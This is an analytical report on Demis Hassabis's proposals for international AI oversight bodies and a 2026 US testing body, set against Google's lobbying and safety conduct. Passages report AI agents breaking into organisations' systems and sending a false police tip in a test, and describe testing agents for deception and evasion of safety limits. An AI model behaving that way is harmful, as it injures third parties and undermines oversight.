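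Hassabis said it had always been his dream that researchers would work together in a rigorous scientific way as AGI came close. During a pause, companies would stop training larger models, whereas a joint project would carry on towards AGI, probably more slowly and with more checks. Scher and colleagues want a halt but reject a joint project. Hassabis accepted the pause and then described the project, so he seems to want time to finish AGI carefully more than he wants to stop.

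His other remarks that week support this. On stage with Amodei, he said that making AI safe was a very tractable technical problem if the best minds had enough time and worked on it together. He feared that separate projects would race one another and leave too little time. He also said that a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get it right, but that this would take coordination.

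In his reply to Bloomberg, Hassabis set the condition that the whole world agree to minimum standards. He said that even a pause by the entire West would not be enough, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Wright points out that this promise is easy to make, because nobody expects every competitor to agree soon. The objection is fair, because supporting a pause only once everyone else has joined does not require Google to change anything in the meantime. Hassabis did not say what Google would do if most of its competitors stopped, or offer to slow down first for a limited time.

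The answer still has some value, because it put the head of a leading laboratory on record as willing to give up a race that his company might win. A government trying to negotiate a pause could hold him to it and ask his competitors for the same promise. If every company said it would stop when the others did, the remaining problem would be getting them to stop at the same time and verifying that they had.

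Checking would require something like an auditing agency, which Hassabis did not mention to Bloomberg. In Paris he had proposed both the laboratory and the inspectors. At Davos he kept the laboratory, the more inspiring idea, but left out the inspectors, who would let competitors trust each other.

In their joint session, Amodei suggested a way to slow down without worldwide agreement. He said that he would also like more time, but that the United States and China could hardly make an enforceable agreement to slow down. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would be mainly between companies such as his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out. However, a chip ban might give China more reason to build its own chips and less reason to join any later agreement.

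At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes said that perhaps everyone should hope AGI would take a bit longer. Hassabis said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world. She replied that the two of them could do something about it.

Six months later, in his July essay, he suggested a mechanism for the pause he had supported hypothetically. He wrote that the proposed American standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. This body was not one of the institutions he had named in 2023.

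### Who should cooperate

Hassabis has usually described cooperation on AI as a global effort. On the 2024 podcast he argued that countries would need common norms for safety and deployment because digital systems cross borders. In Paris he told Axios that rules work only when most nations agree to them. He made the same argument about borders at SXSW London, and at Davos he ruled out a pause by the West alone.

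Some of his remarks in 2025 point towards a narrower group. Google had recently revised its AI principles, and Perrigo asked whether Hassabis had compromised by letting the company sell DeepMind's technology to the American and Israeli militaries. He said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted any more that democratic values would win. He said his laboratory had a "moral duty" to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it was the best in the world, and that this work was very important for the West.

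This is limited evidence, because Hassabis was defending Google's work for governments and was not asked which countries should belong to an international institution. Earlier in the interview, he had called for standards that would apply wherever developers built their systems. Governments can also negotiate with a rival while preparing to defend themselves against it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles.

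Still, the two positions are hard to combine in a joint laboratory. CERN stays out of military work, which helped scientists from rival countries work together there. A CERN for AGI would need the best people from companies that sell to armed forces, and its members would expect the result to have enormous military value. China would have good reason to ask what Google's researchers took back to the company's other customers, and the American government would ask the same about researchers from China.

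The clearest change came in the summer of 2026, when Hassabis began to call for the United States to lead. According to Nicol-Schwarz, he and Amodei told leaders at the G7 summit, including President Trump, that America should lead international cooperation on AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that the United States should take the first step because of its economic and technical standing, and that he hoped other countries would then reach a consensus on the most serious risks.

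Such a coalition would probably begin with America's allies, but Hassabis had said in January that action by the West alone was no use. The two can reasonably be reconciled. A pause needs almost everyone to take part, because it fails if one capable competitor keeps going. A test that companies must pass before selling a model in a large market can work with one country, because foreign companies that want to sell there must pass it too. Hassabis wrote that his framework could cover frontier models from any country.

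A test for entering a market does not apply to a model that its developer keeps at home or sells only elsewhere. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* therefore questioned why China would follow an American standards body. The new approach is easier to start than a worldwide agreement, but it postpones the part that Hassabis had described in Paris and Davos as most important.

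His view of who should go first changed, but nothing in these statements suggests that he came to prefer a permanent club of allies. In October 2026, after becoming chair of Google DeepMind, he again asked for an international body. At a summit in Dublin, he said it should set standards for developing and using AI safely, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026).

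Hassabis cited recent attacks by AI agents as a reason to act. Agents had tried to get into the systems of real organisations, for instance, and one had sent a false tip to the police during an automated test. He called such cases early warnings. He said they had done limited damage because the AI systems were not yet very powerful, but that serious incidents could follow within a year or two unless companies and governments did more to make those AI systems secure.

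He wanted a certification process that was proportionate to the risks and could change quickly with the technology. This is the closest he has come to proposing the auditing agency since Paris, because certification involves checking a system against a standard. But in the remarks that Aristegui Noticias quotes, he doesn't say whether the international body would do the checking. If the Dublin statement counts as a mention of the agency, he has mentioned it three times, and five of the ten statements name no body, rather than six.

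### A steady aim or a shrinking plan

One reading of this record is that Hassabis has had the same aim throughout and mentions whichever part of it suits the question. He wants countries to agree on how to manage the arrival of AGI before it happens. He talks about a joint laboratory when an interviewer asks about a pause, and about certification when an audience is worried about attacks by AI agents. He told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he was already "on record" about what he wanted. That is true of the CERN idea, which he raised in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

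His general caution goes back further. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Perrigo that he would advocate "*not* moving fast and breaking things". In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as having a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely over the line was much more important than the commercial race. The same article reports that he responded to ChatGPT's launch with "This is war", so the concern has not kept him from competing hard.

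The other reading is that Hassabis's plan shrank as politics got worse. He first proposed three bodies in a definite order. By 2025 he was leaving out the AI version of the IPCC, and after Paris he left out the IAEA equivalent too. He still talked about an AI version of CERN, which he called the best path in 2024, a hope in 2025 and a dream in 2026. He gave the reason himself several times, saying that cooperation had become difficult.

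By July 2026 other people were using Hassabis's old comparison to the IAEA more than he was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set out the proposals of three AI laboratory leaders that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led forum, similar to the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA.

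The second reading explains the order of events better, but it has two problems. First, the CERN idea became more ambitious, going from safety research to a joint effort to build the most powerful technology in the world. Second, that change had happened by August 2024, before the Trump administration took office and before the Paris summit, so neither can have caused it. If a CERN for AGI had "always" been his dream, as he told Bloomberg, the safety centre he described to the Guardian may have been the cautious version of an older and larger idea.

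Besides politics, the shortage of time probably mattered. In Paris, Hassabis gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within five years. By May 2026 he was talking about four years or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That left little time to build three institutions one after another. Even if the United States and China had been on perfect terms, it would have been reasonable to start with whatever one willing government could set up quickly.

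The evidence partly supports both readings. Hassabis called for international cooperation every year from 2023 to 2026, and he was still describing a CERN for AGI in January 2026. But he set out the full sequence of three institutions only in the October 2023 interview. The closest he came afterwards was in Paris sixteen months later, when he named two institutions. Since then, his most detailed proposal has been for an American body. In Dublin he called for an international one but gave no plan for creating it.

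## Whether Google's lobbying served the proposal

Google's lobbying gave the three institutions little or no visible help. While Hassabis was calling for countries to cooperate on AI, the company's lobbyists in Washington worked on bills about chips, child safety, copyright, energy and jobs. Google opposed a California bill that would have made it hire outside auditors, but it let some outsiders test its models and signed a European code that calls for independent testing. Its attitude to auditing has depended mostly on who would do the audits and whether Google could refuse them.

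### What Google spent and what it lobbied on

Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, about half as much as Meta, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Google's reported quarterly spending stayed within a narrow range for a year. It was $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), a data service that tracks the filings, and $3.6 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Quiver Quantitative recorded $3.35 million for the fourth quarter and $2.86 million for the first quarter of 2026.

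For April to June 2026, the non-profit Issue One gives a higher figure of $5.3 million in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and counts 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet. The $5.3 million covers all of Alphabet, while Quiver Quantitative's figures come from the filings of one unit, Google Client Services, so comparing them does not show how much spending rose between the two quarters. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), so Alphabet spent less than that.

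Each filing gives one total covering all subjects, from online advertising to taxes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much was spent on AI. The totals may also be too low. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) reports an analysis by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group found that Google and Alphabet had used an internal reorganisation to leave the value of senior executives' lobbying out of their disclosures. The omission matters here because Pichai, Walker and Hassabis are the people most likely to have raised the idea of an international body with a government.

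Google's lobbying budget in Brussels was about €4.5 million a year, joint fifth among technology companies, according to research by two campaign groups cited in AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. The same groups found that AI was the subject of more lobbying than any other in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). In the 2026 ranking, Meta, Amazon and Apple led the sector, with Apple third at €8 million, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026), so Google's declared budget was no higher than €8 million.

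Federal filings also list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 and its report for April to June 2026 each cover more than a dozen policy areas. An international AI body would most likely appear under science, trade or foreign relations, but Google lists no such body under those headings in either report.

The entries closest to the proposal are American measures. Google lobbied on a bill to promote US leadership in technical standards, and on the CREATE AI Act, which would give American researchers shared computing power and data. In the 2026 report, Google lists more than twenty bills under labour, mostly on jobs, training and AI education. Six months earlier, that section listed only one bill, on competition in advertising.

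Both reports also list the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported advanced chips end up. International inspectors would need to make much the same check. But the reporting form has no field for a company's position on a bill, so the entries don't show whether Google supported or opposed the act.

Google does not mention an international body in these filings, but this is only modest evidence that it did not lobby for one. The two reports cover six months out of more than three years. In the sections on AI, Google lists only the Senate and the House of Representatives as the places it lobbied, whereas plans for a new international agency would probably begin at the White House or the State Department.

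Congress also had no prominent bill to create an AI version of the IAEA. But that does not fully explain the omission, because Google also lists subjects with no bill attached, such as "AI principles" and "Ukraine Response", and could have listed international oversight of AI in the same way.

### California's audit bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, is the best test of Google's attitude to compulsory audits. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

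Google opposed the bill directly. LAist reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft had each sent lawmakers a long letter. The companies had been vocal in their opposition but had said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, and Google declined to comment on those. Google's opposition to the whole bill does not prove that it objected to the audits in particular, since it may have minded the threat of lawsuits more. But if Google would have accepted the audits in exchange for getting its way on everything else, no one could have known that unless it said so.

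Several industry groups also campaigned against the bill. In a letter published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a coalition urged legislators to vote no. The coalition argued that computing power and cost were poor ways to decide which models were dangerous, and asked whether a developer could ever show "reasonable care" if it could not rule out misuse by others. Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation.

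Google's responsibility for these letters is limited. It paid the CCIA $7 million in the third quarter of 2024, while the association was opposing SB 1047, but LAist connects that money to a campaign against bills to fund journalism. The payment is therefore not evidence that Google funded the association's work on AI.

One of the industry's objections to SB 1047 would also apply to Hassabis's auditing agency. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by the trade association NetChoice, says the bill's basic problem is that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". An AI version of the IAEA would also have to examine development, because inspecting a model only after someone had misused it would be too late. Anyone who fully accepts this objection therefore cannot consistently support the agency.

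Google does not seem to hold that view now, since the American body it proposed in June 2026 would check developers' procedures and initially use SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Google agrees with the CCIA that the threshold is a poor measure of danger, but does not treat that as a reason to oppose such a body.

Some of Hassabis's staff disagreed with Google over the bill. In September 2024, employees at leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, signed a statement supporting the bill, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

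### State laws and federal pre-emption

In March 2025 Google asked the Trump administration to support a federal law that would override state laws on frontier AI. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

Google's request shows that it wanted pre-emption, but not that it lobbied for this particular version. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 lists the budget bill, H.R. 1, without naming any part of it. By then the bill had been law for months, without the moratorium, so the entry does not show what Google did in the spring.

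President Trump later sought some of the same result through an executive order, which Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. Google had asked for something similar, as had many other companies, and the order alone does not show whose lobbying worked.

Meanwhile, states passed milder laws than SB 1047. California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. In its June 2026 white paper, Google wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring published frameworks. That position was friendlier than the one it took on SB 1047, but Google was already publishing its own framework, so such a law would have required it to change little.

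Google was also spending on California's elections by then. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that Google, Meta and other technology interests had provided at least 20% of contributions to outside groups spending on the 2026 legislative races. The companies wanted to fight state rules that they said could stifle the industry. The figure combines many donors, and the bills they cared about included ones on data centres as well as AI safety. Still, the spending suggests that Google continued to care about state regulation after it accepted published frameworks.

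### The European code

In Europe, Google agreed to more outside checking. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

When Walker announced Google's decision, he said that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, and that he was concerned about requirements that might expose trade secrets. That concern would be greater with an international inspectorate, because its inspectors would come from many countries.

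Signing the code is evidence that Google can accept outside evaluators, but weaker evidence that it wants them, because the AI Act applied to Google whether it signed or not, and signing offered a simpler way to comply. Euronews (2025) reported that by October 2025 the European Commission was considering ways to reduce the burden on companies, though the Commission said it was not planning to pause the rules. Google's Brussels budget does not show which changes the company asked for.

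The company also raises European rules with Congress. Both of its federal filings list the EU's laws on digital markets and online services under trade, but not the AI Act.

### Letting outsiders test its models

Google DeepMind had introduced its own safety rules in May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described three steps:

- Researchers work out the lowest level of capability at which a model could help cause severe harm. They began with four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research itself.
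- They test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches that level.
- When a model sets off the warning, the company applies a plan to protect its weights from theft and limit misuse. The plan takes account of the model's benefits as well as its risks.

As long as Google sets the thresholds, runs the tests and weighs the benefits itself, outsiders have to trust it. The framework commits the company to looking for particular dangers, so an auditor would have something to check. Dragan and colleagues wrote that they wanted to work with governments, academics and other companies on common standards, but they did not mention an outside auditor.

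At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). It made further safety commitments at an international summit in 2024. On 25 March 2025, the company released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone, without publishing any information about safety testing. The release date comes from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

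Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card, the usual safety report, because the company considered the release experimental. Google published details of specific evaluations on 28 April, 34 days after the release. In the 17-page document, according to TIME, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them.

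On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its 2024 commitments in an open letter to Hassabis (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, also objected that Google had not disclosed whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was among the outside testers.

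A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with a "diverse group of external experts", including the research groups Apollo Research and Dreadnode. That addresses the worry that nobody outside Google had examined the model, but not the complaint that the public had to wait more than a month for the results.

Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter suggests. One of the 2024 commitments was to report a model's capabilities publicly, but it set no deadline. The date of public release is also arguably less of a concern, because much of the danger from a powerful model may come while a company is using it internally. Google has a weaker defense on the White House pledge, which covered public releases, because anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day.

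If an inspectorate's rules apply when a company releases a model, and the company decides what counts as a release, it can delay the check by calling the model "experimental" while millions of people use it. The inspectorate would need its own definition of a release, perhaps based on how many people have access.

The episode also fits the UN scientific panel's complaint that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. Google gave outsiders access, but it decided who got it and when to publish the findings. Google has since moved closer to formal auditing. In September 2026, it agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord, though it did not join the Paris Declaration that November.

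### The lapsed ban on military use

Even if Hassabis sincerely wanted all three institutions, he might not have been able to commit Google to them. The best evidence is that an earlier condition of his did not last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he insisted on a contractual clause prohibiting military use of DeepMind's technology, according to *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025). After several corporate restructurings that protection was gone, and by 2025 Google was selling the technology to armed forces.

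Hassabis denied to Perrigo that he had given up the ban to keep Google's computing power and pursue AGI. He again said he had done so because the world had become more dangerous.

If Hassabis's explanation is right, he changed his mind and was not overruled by Google, and outsiders should expect that he might also change his mind about international institutions if circumstances changed. If Perrigo's suspicion of a compromise is right, there is even less reason to rely on Hassabis's word. He had more bargaining power in 2014, when Google wanted to buy his company, than he would have later as a Google executive. The contractual promise he obtained then lasted roughly a decade at most, and a suggestion in a newspaper interview is much weaker than a contract.

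Both explanations are also arguments for his proposal. After the sale, DeepMind and Google belonged to the same corporate group, so no independent party had an obvious interest in enforcing the clause. A treaty with outside inspectors would not depend on one executive's views or one company's structure.

This comparison has limits, because a military ban would have lost Google customers, whereas an international inspectorate might burden its competitors as much as Google. Google could have found it easier to keep a promise that its rivals also had to keep.

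### Proposal and conduct side by side

The table compares Hassabis's original proposal with Google's own actions. "Supports" means the action would help create that kind of institution, or that Google accepted the kind of checking it would do. "Opposes" means the action would make such checking harder.

| Statement or action | Scientific panel | Joint research | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Guardian interview, October 2023 | Supports | Supports | Supports, perhaps one day |
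| Google's white paper, May 2023 | Silent | Supports multinational research centres | Silent on international audits |
| Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Letter against SB 1047, 2024 | Silent | Silent | Opposes |
| Response on the AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Silent | Silent | Opposes repeated tests by other governments |
| Sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside testers, 2025 | Silent | Silent | Supports |
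| Signing the EU code, July 2025 | Silent | Silent | Supports, with reservations |
| Federal lobbying reports, late 2025 and mid-2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Google's white paper, June 2026 | Silent | Silent | Supports, through an American body |

None of these actions by Google supported or opposed a scientific panel. Manyika's work on the UN report is not in the table because he did it as co-chair of an international group. The only support for joint research came before Hassabis's interview.

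Google's position on auditing varied with who would be in charge. It accepted testers it had chosen, evaluators under a European code it had signed and, by 2026, auditors under an American body that its industry would fund. It opposed a state law that would have required audits, and it opposed a system in which many governments each tested its models. An international agency with its own inspectors would be more like the arrangements Google opposed than the ones it accepted.

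### Cheap talk or separate questions

Sceptics see a familiar tactic in this record, in which an executive praises a global institution that nobody is close to creating while the company resists rules that might take effect next year. In their view, the praise makes the company look responsible but requires it to do almost nothing.

A made-up example shows why the difference in timing matters. Suppose a company expects binding audits to cost it $100 million, whoever imposes them. If it thinks a state bill has a 50% chance of becoming law, the bill's expected cost is $50 million. If it thinks an international inspectorate has a 2% chance of being created, the expected cost is $2 million. The company could therefore support the inspectorate and fight the bill even if it disliked both equally.

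SB 1047 is the sceptics' best evidence because it would have made audits compulsory if the governor had signed it. Google opposed it less than a year after Hassabis had suggested an auditing agency. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro also supports their case, since publishing a safety report on time didn't require a treaty or China's agreement.

The filings strengthen this case only slightly. If Google had wanted to turn Hassabis's proposal into policy, its more than one hundred lobbyists could easily have asked Congress to support a scientific panel. The absence of such a request from the filings suggests that the proposal was not a priority, but companies don't lobby for everything they would welcome.

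Defenders reply that domestic rules and international institutions address different problems. A law that binds one company or state does not restrain developers elsewhere, so a careful company may lose ground to a less careful one. A company can therefore refuse to accept a restriction alone but sincerely agree to it if everyone else does. Similarly, a government that would not disarm alone may sign a treaty under which its rival also disarms.

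This defence works well for pre-emption. American states cannot join treaties, and an international agency would find it easier to deal with one national system than with fifty. Asking for a federal framework is compatible with wanting an IAEA for AI, and might even help create one, provided the federal rules are binding enough to make inspection worthwhile. However, the rules Google proposed in 2025 were mostly voluntary.

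The defence is weaker for SB 1047. The bill would also have applied to Google's main American competitors, because they all do business in California. It would not have covered a Chinese company that did no business there, so the worry about losing ground abroad was still reasonable. But a yearly audit is a small burden compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and it is hard to see how an audit alone would have put Google far behind. A defender would have to rely on objections to other parts of the bill, such as its liability rules.

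The need for everyone to act together does not explain Google's silence about the scientific panel either. A panel restrains nobody, so no company would fall behind by supporting it first. Perhaps Google thought that the UN and the International AI Safety Report already filled this role, or it may not have wanted to argue for a UN body to an administration that disliked such bodies. Staying silent for either reason would be a sensible business decision, but it would not have advanced Hassabis's proposal.

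Hassabis himself did more than the lobbying reports show. He played a significant part in the first three AI summits, according to Perrigo, and he spoke to G7 leaders at their private lunch in June 2026. If he made a detailed request for an inspectorate on those occasions, Google's most useful lobbying for the proposal would be missing from the filings. However, the account of the lunch mentions only a US-led coalition.

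The sceptics are right that Google's visible lobbying did not serve the proposal. They also claim that Google used talk of global institutions to avoid rules at home, but nobody has produced the evidence of intent this would require. Google's later support for American audits also counts against this claim, since a company that only wanted delay would have had less reason to propose a body that could check its models before release.

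### Documents that would settle the question

A few documents could show which reading is closer to the truth:

- **Google's letter on SB 1047, and any letters it sent on SB 53 and the RAISE Act before lawmakers voted.** If Google accepted audits in principle and objected to liability or to state control, the defenders' case would be much stronger. If it objected to outside auditors as such, Hassabis's agency would have faced the same objection.
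- **Google's messages to the White House and the State Department before the UN voted on its scientific panel in August 2025.** A request to support the panel would show that the company was helping in private. Advice to oppose it would be far more damaging than silence.
- **Notes from executives' meetings with the British government and the European Commission.** These could show whether Hassabis or Walker asked for an international body, and whether either offered to let its inspectors into Google's data centres.
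- **Google's agreements with the UK AI Security Institute, with the date on which the institute received each model.** Access well before release, with time to act on the results, would be good evidence that Google accepts being checked. Access afterwards would be worth much less.
- **The 2014 sale agreement and the papers that ended its military clause.** They would show whether Hassabis agreed to the change when it happened or defended it only later.

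Internal planning documents from around October 2023 would be the most useful evidence. They might show that Google's policy staff planned to promote the three institutions and then dropped the plan, and they may record the reason. They might also show that the staff learned of the proposal from the Guardian, which would mean it was Hassabis's own proposal and not a company position.

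## Whether the US standards body he proposed in 2026 replaces the three institutions

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a plan for an American organisation that would test the most capable AI models before release. His essay does not mention a scientific panel, a joint laboratory or the IAEA, but he hopes other countries will use the American effort as a basis for shared standards. Google had proposed a similar body in its June white paper. Google and Hassabis were therefore asking for much the same thing in 2026, unlike in 2023.

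Hassabis wanted a body with federal oversight. By the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without federal oversight, and the White House had settled for voluntary promises. Whether the American plan is a step towards the three institutions depends on these later versions as well as on the essay.

### The events of June 2026

On 17 June the G7 leaders held a working lunch with technology executives in Evian-les-Bains, France. President Trump, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis attended, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. At the summit, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a US-led coalition on AI, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. The essay came four weeks later and described what the United States might actually set up.

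At the time, an executive order had created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give national-security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, with a 30-day review window. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

In the same month, however, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, a tool for keeping sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public after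 talks and testing with the Commerce Department.

Hassabis told Axios that the freeze was "a bit of a wake-up call". He probably had his plan before then, because he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before he published it. But the freeze gave every frontier company a business reason to want a regular procedure, since a review with known tests and a fixed length is much easier to plan for than an overnight order. Only Washington could offer that, because an inspectorate in Vienna could not have lifted an American export order.

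### How the body would work

Hassabis modeled the proposed standards body on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the law requires most of them to join. It writes rules for them, examines their business and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

Hassabis wants AI companies to provide most of the new body's funding. It would need a lot of money to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power that large tests require. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should form the majority and should include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

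The body would have to decide which models count as frontier models. It would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and update them as models improved. Google's white paper starts with the computing power used in training and turns to capabilities later. Hassabis's method starts with capabilities, so it would catch a powerful model trained with little computing power, which a computing threshold might miss.

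Someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply to a model, and a company that wanted to avoid the rules could keep the model's scores down. Hassabis expects companies to want to qualify, because being called a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. That is plausible for a company that advertises its models as the best in the world, but one that wants to release a model without an examination might not care about the title.

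At first, Frontier Labs would share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis would also encourage them to publish technical details, protect their systems from intruders, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Developers would also work with the body after release to fix critical weaknesses.

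The voluntary stage would have added little to the June executive order, which already offered a 30-day review. Making a pass compulsory would be the real change, but Hassabis says little about how to get there. He writes that it could follow "quickly", but does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Companies could delay the change for a long time by disputing the tests. Congress would probably also have to pass a law.

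The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories, which do much of the government's weapons research, would help with tests that concern national security. Testers could check AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for deception and attempts to get around safety limits. They could also check that a model reasons in text people can read, so testers can see how it reached an answer.

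Initially the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies it was testing. Developers could train a model on questions like those in the tests, so that it scores well without being any safer. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop enough expertise to write held-out tests, which the companies would not see in advance. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and replace any that had become too easy. Outside auditors would help with the assessments.

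If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. In the essay, Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide on one. An American-run slowdown would be narrower than the worldwide pause he supported at Davos in January. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) mentions "Plan A", an earlier blueprint by several influential researchers in which countries would coordinate to delay superintelligence. Hassabis would start with American control over a slowdown, and he doesn't explain how other countries would get a share of that control.

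Hassabis told Axios that setting up the body should take "months" and that it should ideally be running before the end of the year.

### What it keeps from the 2023 proposal

| Function | Three institutions, October 2023 | Standards body, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | A scientific panel like the IPCC | Tests of individual models; the essay mentions no reports to other governments |
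| Joint research | An international centre for safety research | The body develops tests; companies fund their own safety research |
| Auditing | An agency like the IAEA, perhaps one day | The body's main job from the start, first voluntary and then compulsory |
| Membership | Governments, if it followed the three examples | AI companies, under US government supervision |
| Enforcement | Not specified; the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council | A frontier model that fails stays out of the US market |
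| China | A likely member, since it belongs to the IPCC and the IAEA | The essay does not name it; Chinese frontier models could face the same test |

The biggest change is in the order. Hassabis put auditing last in 2023, but his 2026 proposal starts with it and has the auditor write the tests as it goes along.

One explanation is that others had already done some of the early work, since both the UN's scientific panel and Yoshua Bengio's group had published reports by July 2026. The standards body could then be a late stage of the 2023 sequence, starting in one country. But Hassabis does not mention the panel or Bengio's reports in the essay, or suggest that the new body should use their findings.

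The new plan has stronger enforcement. The IAEA depends on the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto, while a government can keep a product out of its own market without any other country's consent. For Google or OpenAI, losing their American customers would be a far heavier penalty than a critical report from an international agency.

Nothing in the plan does the job of a joint laboratory. The body's tests might be useful to researchers everywhere, but Hassabis does not promise in the essay to share them. He also leaves out the joint project to build AGI that he had described at Davos six months earlier. He comes closest to it near the end, where he writes of "bringing the best minds together" but does not propose an institution for them.

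The standards body could therefore replace only the IAEA-style inspectorate, and only for developers who want American customers. It leaves the IPCC-style panel to the UN, and no one is responsible for the CERN-style laboratory.

### From federal oversight to an industry body

On 23 July the policy researchers Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, but agreement turned out to be further away than they thought. They argued that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on the details of its design.

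The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections.

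The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. He also called for slower AI development that day, and Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

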